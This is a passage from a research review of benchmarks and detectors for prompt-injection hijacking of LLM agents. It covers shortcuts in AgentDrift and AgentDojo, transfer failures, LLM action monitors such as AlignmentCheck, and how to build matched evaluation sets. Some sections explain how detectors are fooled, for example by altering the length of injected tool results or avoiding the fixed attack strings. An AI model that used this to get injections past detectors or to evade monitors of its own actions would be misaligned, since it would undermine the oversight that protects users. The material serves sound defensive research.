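Next, the same language model reviewed every trace. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they contained suspicious content, which hard negatives are supposed to contain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ignored these verdicts and checked 1,200 traces by hand, finding 99.6% of them correctly labelled. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but reading traces one at a time is a poor way to find differences in style between classes, because a trace can look normal and still contain a word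 that almost never occurs in the other class.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared the categories in other ways and found a serious leak. Each trace has a "world", consisting of an invented user, an employer and a list of contacts. In four of the five domains, most worlds occur in only one kind of trace. This happened because the jobs that generated the different categories started at the same time, and in those domains some started before a shared list of worlds existed and created their own.

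A simple lookup could exploit this by finding each test trace's world in the training data and predicting that world's most common category. It correctly identified whether a trace was attacked 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not attacked". In email, where the jobs had started late enough to share one list, the lookup was right only 47.7% of the time.

Some wording was also very repetitive. Among the injected results, 28.9% included an address at the same invented domain, and about three quarters of the hard negatives mentioned $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend masking these details. To address the leak, they recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders or ensuring that no world appears in both the training and the test data.

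### A baseline that missed the shortcut

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested whether surface cues were enough to solve the benchmark by training a logistic regression on six features of each trace: the number of steps, the number of outside recipients, whether any step had an outside recipient, whether any had an outside web address, the number of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete", and the number of suspicious terms from a list of 26.

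This baseline caught 55.4% of attacks and had an AUROC of 0.734. Its recall was 88.0% for full hijacks, 23.1% for delayed executions and 8.2% for partial hijacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain concluded that keyword shortcuts couldn't solve AgentDrift and that a detector would have to model the sequence of steps.

A month later, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reached a very different result in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They tested several kinds of detector on AgentDrift and on recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Some detectors used only which tools the agent called and behaviour such as the number of steps, while others used the text. They also tested a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. They trained and tested detectors within each benchmark, and also applied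 detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a test covered in the next section.

One of the text detectors was a logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words, weighted so that words common to most traces count for less. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.999. At a threshold that caught 76.3% of attacks, it flagged none of the 825 benign traces and hard negatives in the test data. This detector has no information about the order of the steps, so solving AgentDrift doesn't require modelling that order.

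The token that counted most strongly against an attack was "2026".

| Kind of trace | Training traces containing "2026" |
|---|---|
| Benign | 74.2% |
| Failed attack | 84.8% |
| Hard negative | 0% |
| Attacked | 4.6% |

The current year has nothing to do with whether someone has hijacked an agent. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the pattern to templates that the generator used for each category. The worked examples in the instructions are a plausible origin, but outsiders can't check because Pinjari and Saint-Germain withheld the instructions to keep people from generating attacks with them.

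If the test data have the same shares as the training data, a detector that flags every trace without "2026" would flag 95.4% of the attacks and about 39% of the other traces, for an AUROC of about 0.78. This one token separates the classes better than the baseline's six features.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain included failed attacks to test whether a detector can distinguish an injection that worked from one that the agent resisted. The year also weakens this test, because "2026" occurs in most failed attacks and very few successful ones, so a detector can largely separate the two by checking for it.

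### Why masking single cues changed nothing

Abbasi and colleagues masked the details of the worlds, replaced names, and removed all digits, including those in "2026". None of these changes moved the word-count detector's AUROC by more than 0.001, because many other words carry the same information.

Removing one word that helps separate attacked traces from harmless ones can have little effect on a detector if many other words also separate them. Suppose 20 words occur independently of one another, each in 70% of attacked traces and 30% of harmless ones. One word alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, but counting how many of the 20 occur gives 0.996. Removing one of the words lowers the AUROC only to 0.995. Fomin used this kind of redundancy to explain why deleting 14 shortcut features had so little effect on a prompt-attack detector.

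New splits didn't show that the detectors relied on the templates either. Abbasi and colleagues divided the traces in five ways so that no world occurred in both training and test data. They compared the AUROC of five detectors on each split with the original results and found no clear decrease in any of the 25 comparisons. The detectors' scores therefore didn't depend on the leak that Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured, although the leak was real.

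A task-disjoint split also made no clear difference. A detector that used only the number of calls to each tool scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on familiar ones. Zavrak's metadata detector had done much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, but all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools. Even when the researchers held out an entire domain with all its tools, the word-count detector scored at least 0.98. The same instructions produced the traces in every domain, so the held-out domain contained the template words too.

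### What a low baseline score can prove

The blind classifiers tried on AgentDrift give very different impressions of the benchmark.

| Classifier | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain's baseline | Six surface features | 0.734 |
| Calculated rule | Whether "2026" appears | about 0.78 |
| Abbasi and colleagues' behavioural detector | Ten features, such as trace length and result length | 0.830 |
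| Abbasi and colleagues' word counts | All the text in the steps | 0.999 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the results for the six-feature baseline and the "2026" rule include failed attacks, counted as harmless, while the results from Abbasi and colleagues exclude them. This difference can't explain a gap as large as 0.734 to 0.999.

A weak blind baseline can therefore wrongly clear a benchmark. Its low score shows only that its own features aren't enough to predict the labels, and other simple features may still predict them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose features that a security expert would associate with an attack, such as data going to an outside address, and an expert wouldn't think to include the current year. NotInject's word list had the same limitation, because reviewers kept only words that they already associated with attacks.

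Word counts are a better first check because they can reveal words that nobody suspected and take very little compute. As with prompts, a high score doesn't prove a confound by itself, because some of the words are real evidence of an attack. In AgentDrift, the distribution of "2026" and the different instructions behind each category make the shortcut explanation convincing. Word counts can also miss cues such as the order of steps, so a low score wouldn't rule out all shortcuts.

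This matters for detectors already tested on AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained DriftNet, a small neural network that reads the steps in order, and reported an F1 of 0.983 on a task-disjoint split. DriftNet caught 98.6% of partial hijacks, compared with 11.1% for the six-feature baseline retrained on the same split. They warn that all the traces come from one generator and that the text could reveal the worlds.

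A detector that ignores the order of the steps in an attack can also do extremely well on AgentDrift's traces. DriftNet may use that order, but its high score can't establish that it does, despite what the comparison suggests.

### Fixed attack strings in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced an environment where agents use working tools to carry out tasks and researchers plant injections in the tool results. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and its developers described the attacks they used as relatively simple. Abbasi and colleagues took recorded runs from five models. They labelled a run benign if it had no injection and compromised if the injection achieved the attacker's goal, and scored unsuccessful attacks separately. This gave them 2,294 compromised runs but only 392 benign ones.

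Agents actually performed these tasks, so whole traces were not produced from a generator's template. But the attacks reuse the same wording. Five fixed strings occur in 99.6% of compromised traces and in no benign ones, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. A word-count detector trained and tested within AgentDojo scored 0.996.

Unlike "2026", these strings are part of the attack, so finding one is good evidence that someone planted an instruction. But an attacker can use other words, and a rule that depends on these five strings would then find nothing.

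The rule also can't be used to determine whether the agent obeyed the injection. The same strings occur in 99.6% of compromised traces and 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule's AUROC for separating the two is (1 + 0.996 − 0.947) / 2, or about 0.52. The rule might be acceptable to an operator looking for sessions that contain an injection, but it would barely help one looking for agents that did something harmful.

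The word-count detector did somewhat better. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of compromised traces, it flagged 30.8% of unsuccessful attacks, so it must have used more than the presence of the strings. It may have detected the agent's harmful actions or the style of the model that ran the task.

### Which runs end up in the data

GPT-4o accounts for 81.3% of the compromised AgentDojo traces. If it also supplied a fifth of the benign ones, a detector that only recognised GPT-4o would have an AUROC of about 0.81. RAS-Eval has the same problem by design, because its attacks target one model. Part of the imbalance in AgentDojo could come from the label. A trace counts as compromised only if the attack worked, so the most easily hijacked models supply more of the compromised traces even if every model faces the same attacks.

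Abbasi and colleagues discarded runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed a much larger share of benign runs than of compromised ones.

| Kind of run | Before the filter | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 628 | 236 | 37.6% |
| Compromised | 2,364 | 70 | 3.0% |
| Unsuccessful attack | 7,247 | 2,260 | 31.2% |

The filter also affected models unequally. It discarded 77 of the 132 benign runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that model's share of the benign class fell. Trace length alone separates compromised from benign traces with an AUROC of 0.675, so any rule that removes short runs affects a cue that detectors can use. Removing short benign runs may have made the two classes more alike in length. A filter can make a benchmark harder as well as easier, and researchers can tell which only if they report what it removed from each class and model.

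Processing the recordings can add another model signature. In an earlier version of the study, the software matched each tool call to its result by an identifier. Gemini runs leave the identifier blank and some GPT runs reuse it, so the software attached the wrong results to some calls. When Abbasi and colleagues corrected this, the results changed in 413 of the 2,686 compromised and benign traces. A detector could have learned to recognise the mismatched results as a sign of particular models, one of which supplied most of the attacks.

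The meaning of "compromised" also varies. In 101 compromised traces, the attacker aimed to stop the agent from finishing its task, and AgentDojo counts such an attack as successful whenever the task remains unfinished, even if the agent failed for an unrelated reason. These traces are only about 4% of the compromised traces, so they can't explain the near-perfect results, but a detector can classify them correctly by recognising ordinary failure.

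### Result length as a cue

Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested did not take the text as input, so they couldn't use the template words or fixed strings. They still had access to the length of the tool results, which in AgentDrift differs between attacked and harmless traces. The difference also appears in steps of attacked traces that are unrelated to the injection, which suggests that it comes from the generator.

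Average result length had the largest weight in the detector that used ten behavioural features. On domains with unfamiliar tools, removing the two length features lowered its AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22, while a detector using only those two features scored within about 0.05 of the full version. Result length therefore provided much of the signal that remained when tool names were no longer useful.

An attacker who writes the injected result can change its length. When Abbasi and colleagues changed this length in the attacked test traces, recall collapsed for the detectors that relied on it.

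| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Reimplementation of DriftNet's design, which reads text | 79.6% | 53.1% |

This experiment is stronger evidence that the detectors rely on the cue than a large weight alone would be, because it changed only the length of a result, not the agents' actions. It measured only the detectors' scores, so it is unknown whether the altered injections would still mislead an agent. In AgentDojo, result length is a much weaker cue (AUROC 0.558) and points in the opposite direction, so a detector that learned the AgentDrift pattern would be slightly misled there even if no attacker tried to evade it.

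## Moving detectors between agent benchmarks and to unseen tools, late 2026

Detectors can separate the classes in AgentDrift by its generator's templates and in AgentDojo by its fixed attack strings. Both cues come from how researchers built the benchmarks, so training on one benchmark and testing on the other is harder than any new split of the same data. Abbasi and colleagues did this in one direction, training on AgentDrift's synthetic traces and testing on AgentDojo's recorded runs.

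### Near chance on a new benchmark

Five detectors were trained on 10,656 AgentDrift traces and tested on the compromised and benign AgentDojo runs. The same designs were also trained on AgentDojo runs and tested on AgentDojo runs with new user tasks.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift: AUROC on AgentDojo | Trained inside AgentDojo: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features | 0.482 | 0.741 |
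| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Reimplementation of DriftNet's design | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift performed distinguishably better than chance. At its training threshold, the detector using behavioural features and tool counts flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of compromised ones. The word-count detector flagged no runs. Most of the compromised runs come from GPT-4o, but weighting them to match the mix of models in the benign runs made little difference (0.486 with weighting, 0.473 without).

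The choice of negatives made more difference. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 unsuccessful attacks as negatives, the AUROCs rose to between 0.57 and 0.65. For the detector with tool counts, this implies an AUROC of about 0.64 for telling successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. The detectors may have detected a weak sign of hijacking or responded to differences between the models that produced the two groups.

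### Could the detector have learned the new benchmark at all?

A detector can score near 0.5 on a new benchmark because it learned something in training that doesn't apply there, or because its inputs contain too little information about the new labels, in which case no training data would help. Training and testing the same design on the new benchmark, called a within-target control, helps distinguish these explanations.

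Abbasi and colleagues called a result a failure of transfer only if the detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.80 in the control and met conditions on the AUROC's uncertainty and on precision. The word-count detector, the DriftNet reimplementation and the sequence network met this standard. The behavioural detector did not, so its features are weak on AgentDojo regardless of where it is trained. The result for the detector with tool counts was inconclusive because it missed the standard by 0.003 but met it after the researchers removed 65 benign runs whose user task was one of the benchmark's injection tasks.

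The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Training on AgentDojo itself raised even the behavioural detector's score by about 0.26, so weak features can't fully explain why it failed.

The control also depends on what the training and test data share. In a second version, Abbasi and colleagues also split the data by attacker goal, so that no test goal appeared in training. The three detectors that don't read text then scored only 0.645 to 0.719, while the word-count detector scored 0.987. The sequence network's 0.840 therefore came partly from attack goals it had seen in training, which makes its failure to transfer less clear-cut.

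A high control score can also come from a shortcut. Word counts score 0.996 within AgentDojo largely because the same attack strings recur. This shows that a detector can predict AgentDojo's labels, but not that word counts can recognise a hijacked agent.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control and found a different pattern. The system compares an agent's tool calls and the sources of their arguments with earlier runs, and leaves doubtful cases to a language model. On the paper's own benchmark, it allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. On runs of the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of benign runs.

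That 32-point drop may not be a failure of transfer, because fitting the system mainly on the new runs raised the share of benign runs allowed to only 69.1%. This control may itself have failed for lack of data, since there were 126 benign runs for seven agents, and 11 for the shopping agent. A simpler rule-based version, which needs fewer examples, improved from 79.1% to 87.1%.

### Too many differences between two benchmarks

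AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tasks, tools and attacks, in where their traces come from, and in how they define a successful attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label a trace as attacked if any step serves the attacker, while AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal is reached. A trace in which an agent looks up an account number for an attacker but never sends the money would meet only the first definition.

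One pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction, can't show which of these differences caused the failure. The losses are larger than those Fomin found for prompt detectors, which scored 8 to 17 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing than in cross-validation. But Fomin's detectors were trained on 16 datasets at a time and these on only one, so the comparison doesn't show that agent detectors transfer worse than prompt detectors.

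Unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure, because the behavioural detector doesn't use tool names and still failed. The effect of unfamiliar tools can be measured separately by hiding tool names within a single benchmark.

### Tool coverage

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurred in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues define it as

κ = (1/N) × Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ V]

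where N is the number of tool calls in the test data, aₜ is the tool used in call t, and V is the set of tools in the benign training traces. The expression in brackets counts as 1 if the tool is in V and 0 otherwise. If six of ten test calls go to known tools, coverage is 60%, even if all six go to the same tool.

Coverage is 100% in AgentDrift's standard split and 0% when a whole domain is held out, because AgentDrift's domains share no tools. Coverage between AgentDrift and AgentDojo is 7.5%. Seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the AgentDojo test traces contain none of those seven.

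To lower coverage without changing anything else, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in AgentDrift's test traces.

| Tool coverage | Behavioural features: AUROC | Behavioural features and tool counts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 77.5% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48.3% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 22.5% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

Tool counts improved detection when most tools were familiar but worsened it when most were new. The detectors with and without them were practically tied at 48.3% coverage. The sequence network's score fell much further, from 0.936 at full coverage to 0.674 at zero, and dropped below that of the detector with tool counts somewhere between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage. An operator who chose the network for its score on the standard split would have had the worst of the three detectors if every tool were new.

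The detectors ranked the same way when the researchers held out whole domains. The sequence network scored 0.639 to 0.736, while the behavioural detector scored 0.792 to 0.896. On AgentDojo, however, the detector with tool counts didn't consistently score below the behavioural one when the researchers held out one group of tasks at a time. The reversal may therefore be less common when some tools are shared.

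### Why extra information made the detector worse

The detector with tool counts has all the features of the behavioural detector, so it is surprising that it can do worse. Both are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. Its score (in log-odds) is

score = tool part + behavioural part + constant

If no trace contains a known tool, every tool count is zero, so the tool part of the score is the same for every trace and the ranking depends only on the behavioural part. But the behavioural weights were fitted together with the tool counts. For example, if the name of an email tool and the share of calls that send data both indicate an attack, the regression can divide the weight between them. Without the name, the weight on the share of calls may be too small.

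The tool part also raises every score, because a count of zero is below average for every tool, including tools that mostly occur in harmless traces. In the held-out domains this added 1.65 to 1.90 to the log-odds, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. A constant increase doesn't affect the ranking, but it moves many harmless traces above the threshold.

The sequence network has a different version of the problem. It represents each tool by a list of 32 numbers learned during training, with a separate list for unknown tools. Since no training trace contains an unknown tool, the network never learns useful values for that list. In the held-out domains, harmless traces scored 6.5 higher in log-odds than harmless training traces, compared with 0.5 higher on the standard split. Changing only the network's random starting values could change whether the old threshold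 would flag too much or too little.

### Training with missing tools

Dropout trains a detector to handle missing information by hiding some of its inputs. For the sequence network, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool with the unknown-tool marker 20% of the time. For the logistic regression, they added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
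|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

Dropout kept the network's false-positive rate nearly flat and didn't hurt performance when all the tools were familiar, but it didn't recover the information that tool names had provided. When none of the tools were familiar, the network still ranked traces less well than the ten behavioural features alone. In the held-out domains, the logistic regression with dropout ranked traces almost exactly as the behavioural detector did. Dropout mainly trains a detector to rely on behaviour when the tools are unfamiliar.

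### Why thresholds still fail

The DriftNet reimplementation converts the text of each step, including the tool's name, into a sentence embedding, so it can handle new tool names without a special marker for unknown tools. It ranked traces well in all five held-out domains, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959.

Its threshold didn't carry over nearly as well. The false-positive rate was 0.1% on the standard split but rose to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. In banking and email, the detector instead missed more attacks, with recall falling to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. A change of domain can therefore shift the scores even when the detector has learned to handle every kind of input involved.

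Operators can partly correct this without labels. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain to set a threshold that would flag the same share of traces as before. For the detector with tool counts, this lowered the average false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But keeping the old alert rate makes sense only if attacks are about as common in the new domain as in the old data.

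Thresholds can also fail for a detector that wasn't trained on the benchmark. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a general-purpose detector on Tensor Trust, where an attacker tries to make a model grant access without the right code. The detector had an AUROC of 0.953, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095. It was given the model's answer but not the attacker's input, so it couldn't distinguish a mistaken "access granted" from a correct one. Adding the input raised F1 to 0.716 but lowered the AUROC by 0.038.

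### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

AlignmentCheck, one of the detectors in the study by Abbasi and colleagues, did much better on AgentDojo. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe it in *LlamaFirewall*. It uses a prompt with a few worked examples to have a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set.

Abbasi and colleagues gave the model the user's request and the agent's tool calls with their arguments, but not the tool results, which contain the injections. The monitor flagged a trace if the model flagged any step in it.

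| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| AgentDojo: compromised runs flagged | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| AgentDojo: benign runs flagged | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| AgentDojo: unsuccessful attacks flagged | 21.2% | 6.3% |
| AgentDrift: AUROC | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| AgentDrift: attacked traces flagged | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| AgentDrift: harmless traces flagged | 22.1% | 31.3% |

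The AgentDojo results are good evidence that hijacked agents can be recognised without training on the benchmark. The model couldn't read the fixed attack strings in the tool results or use the results' length. The word-count detector trained inside AgentDojo flagged 30.8% of unsuccessful attacks, and both models flagged fewer, as expected of a monitor that judges what the agent did. The researchers recorded their predictions about the monitor before running it, but completed the plan for the other transfer tests after seeing the results.

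AlignmentCheck was less impressive on AgentDrift, where its AUROC with Llama was slightly below the 0.879 of the logistic regression trained there. With Claude, it flagged harmless traces at about eight times the rate it did on AgentDojo. Some increase is to be expected, since AgentDrift includes harmless traces designed to look suspicious. Still, an operator who had measured false alarms only on AgentDojo would have greatly underestimated their rate on AgentDrift.

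The high AgentDojo score could also be partly due to Meta's own work with that benchmark. Chennabasappa and colleagues had evaluated AlignmentCheck on public AgentDojo runs from ten models, where it lowered the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. They also compared prompting techniques. If they used AgentDojo results to choose the released prompt, the prompt could be fitted to the benchmark even though no model was trained on it. Abbasi and colleagues raise this possibility, but there is no direct evidence of it. On a separate benchmark that Meta built, the monitor caught over 80% of attacks with under 4% false positives, which suggests that it is useful beyond AgentDojo.

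A Llama 3.3 model also wrote AgentDrift's traces, so familiarity with the generator may have helped Llama on that benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.039 higher than Claude's on AgentDrift but 0.004 lower on AgentDojo. That possible advantage doesn't undermine the AgentDojo result, because Claude, which comes from another company, did about as well there.

### How much depends on the prompt

Abbasi and colleagues tested one prompt, and other prompts can give very different results. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge 10,054 examples from three indirect-injection datasets and three benign ones, changing only the prompt.

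| Prompt | Indirect injections caught | Benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The choice of prompt affected how well the judge separated attacks from benign text, as well as how strict it was. With a prompt that named indirect injection, the judge caught twice as many attacks as with the basic question, with fewer false alarms. The security-analyst prompt had the highest AUROC under the yes/no formula, about 0.87, but with it the judge flagged 40.6% of ordinary OpenOrca instructions and 91.1% of benign BIPIA emails. A fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason first, produced no usable answers on attacks because the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

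Larger models are also sensitive to the prompt. Sequeira and colleagues built a judge on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a carefully tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of benign runs, but with a basic prompt those rates were only 75.5% and 82.0%. Random variation between calls was a much smaller problem. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 AlignmentCheck calls with each model, 97% of the verdicts were the same.

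### Fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks

In October 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared detectors that companies and researchers had released. These detectors classify individual tool results, not whole traces. To get harmless results, the study replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, without running a language model. It then planted attacks in the data and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean replay.

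The first three columns show the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of benign examples. The last two show false positives at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo: caught | τ-bench: caught | BIPIA: caught | AgentDojo: benign flagged | τ-bench: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
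| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of detectors is in the same order on both benchmarks and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When detectors were ranked by attacks caught, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only 15 detectors, neither value is distinguishable from zero. When they were ranked by false positives, tau was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so a detector that often flags harmless tool results on one is likely to do so on the other.

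PIGuard gives the same scores as InjecGuard, whose training data include full examples from BIPIA. PIGuard did extremely well on BIPIA, even on attacks missing from that training data. The data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that the study planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of attacks that used the other nine. Having an attack's wording in the training data apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was new.

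The study concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation. Its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and the study found no text from the three benchmarks in the training sources it checked. But a similar form isn't enough, because Sheltron also had agent-style training data and caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks.

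The study also tested two language models as judges, with a prompt that included the user's request. They caught 55% to 57% of attacks on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% on τ-bench, but only 8% to 15% on BIPIA. AgentDojo's attacks all contain instructions for the agent to take an action, while some of BIPIA's only change how it answers the user. One judge caught 1% of the attacks that only change the answer, perhaps because it was asked about actions. AlignmentCheck also judges actions, so its high score on AgentDojo may not extend to these attacks.

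## Building an evaluation set whose result survives a change of split

The rankings of fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks were nearly unrelated, so the choice of benchmark would have decided which detector looked best. No single dataset can represent every deployment, but designers can collect attacks and harmless examples in the same way, choose splits that each remove one cue, and publish checks that would expose the remaining cues. The worked example below applies these steps to a dataset for detecting hijacked agents. Its counts are invented, but most of its design choices address faults that researchers have found in real benchmarks.

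### Running the same tasks with and without the attack

The design has four simulated applications, including a bank and an office suite, with 30 user tasks each. Four language models perform all 120 tasks. Of the 60 tools, 12 are shared by all the applications, and each application has 12 of its own. Attackers have 40 goals, ten per application. Six writers (three people and three language models) each write one attack text for every goal, which gives 240 texts in eight formats, from a plain sentence to a block signed with the user's name.

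Each text names a different bank account or email address. Kale and Vishwanath point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) that AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application. A detector can therefore do well on AgentDojo partly by memorizing the account.

Each model first performs the task undisturbed. The researchers then change one of its tool results, chosen at random, and let the model continue from that point. The clean and altered runs are therefore identical up to the change, and they share the same tools and log format.

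| Kind of run | Runs per task and model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1,920 |
| Injection in a tool result | 10 | 4,800 |
| Harmless look-alike in a tool result | 4 | 1,920 |
| User asks for an action that an attacker would also want | 2 | 960 |
| All | 20 | 9,600 |

The look-alikes are harmless notices by the same six writers as the attacks, in the same eight formats and of about the same length. In the fourth row, the user might ask the agent to forward an invoice to an outside address. Because the set includes those runs, a detector can't identify attacks by the action alone.

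For every run, the researchers record the task, application, model version, available tools, attack text, goal, writer, format, position of the altered result, date, and logging software version. They also publish their instructions to the writers, whereas AgentDrift withheld its own.

Applying the same filters to both classes is necessary but not sufficient. Abbasi and colleagues kept only runs with at least two tool calls, which removed a far larger share of the benign runs than of the compromised ones, since a hijacked agent usually makes extra calls. A safer filter uses only properties that the attack can't change. Before running anything, they could have dropped the tasks that need only one call.

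### What matched negatives change

Kale and Vishwanath measured how this kind of matching affects probes. They ran six open models on AgentDojo and scored each moment just before the agent acts. In the usual evaluation, which they call "standard", the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two classes therefore also differ in position in the conversation and length of text.

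A logistic regression on seven numbers, four for position and three for length, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in this evaluation without using the model's activations or the words. Its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins (the same moment of the same task without the injection) and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes, which also add text.

Kale and Vishwanath then trained one type of classifier on different data. The figures are medians over the six models. The first four columns of results use the default threshold, and the last uses one that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

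| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | New applications: clean twins flagged | New applications: successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% | 39% | 76% |
| Standard and all moments of clean runs | 26% | 91% | 54% | 26% | 97% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 24% | 91% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 16% | 74% |
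| Standard, twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 6% | 78% |
| All of these and plain-text attacks | 17% | 11% | 33% | 6% | 82% |

Each kind of negative mostly removes the shortcut it was made for. Training with clean twins stops the probe from relying on position, but it still flags 89% of look-alikes. Training with look-alikes largely stops it from reacting to formatting. False alarms also fell by more than half on the harmless instructions, even though none of the training sets contained any. These are sentences meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

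This is close to the comparison that nobody had made for prompt detectors, in which the same classifier is trained on two kinds of data and tested on the same cases. But the "new" applications still belong to AgentDojo, and the gain there is smaller than it looks from the false alarms alone. Matched data raised the AUROC for telling attacks from their clean twins from 0.92 to 0.98 in familiar applications, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 in new ones. The share of plain-text attacks flagged in new applications also fell from 89% to 58%, so much of the improvement there came from the classifier giving lower scores to attacks and clean cases alike.

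### What matching can remove by mistake

A detector should treat a block of text that claims to come from the user as suspicious, but training on look-alikes makes the probe give that format less weight. In new applications, the probe trained with clean runs alone caught 97% of successful attacks, while the one trained with twins and look-alikes caught 78%. The two thresholds may produce different false-alarm rates there, so the 19-point gap may partly reflect that difference. Still, a team whose real traffic contains almost no harmless text in this format may be missing more attacks in exchange for protection it doesn't need. The worked design therefore reports results with and without the look-alikes.

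Matching on anything that happens after the injection is worse. If the researchers kept only pairs of hijacked and clean runs with equal numbers of tool calls, they would discard most runs in which the agent did the attacker's task as well as the user's, and keep those in which it swapped one action for another. Hijacking causes the extra calls, so a detector should be allowed to use them.

A third mistake is to match harmful and harmless examples so closely that the label changes its meaning. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 65 injection shells (the text around the injected request) from three public benchmarks and uses a script to put a harmful and a harmless request into the same ten shells. Each shell appears equally often with both labels, so a detector can't predict the label by recognising the shell. It can't rely on a generator's style either, because no language model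 writes any of the text. This control is excellent for testing detectors of harmful requests. But Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent for something other than what its user requested, and by that definition a harmless request in an attacker's shell can also be an injection. A hijacking detector that correctly flagged both versions would score only 0.5.

Matched examples can also introduce a cue. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes sensitive words such as "chlorine gas" in both harmful and harmless examples. The harmless versions take one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism, name four to six real statutes, cases or other references, and end with a statement that the content must not give operational detail. The sensitive words no longer predict the label, but the references might. The closing statement might too, if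 it remains in the finished prompts, and an attacker could easily add either one to a harmful prompt.

### When the label undoes the matching

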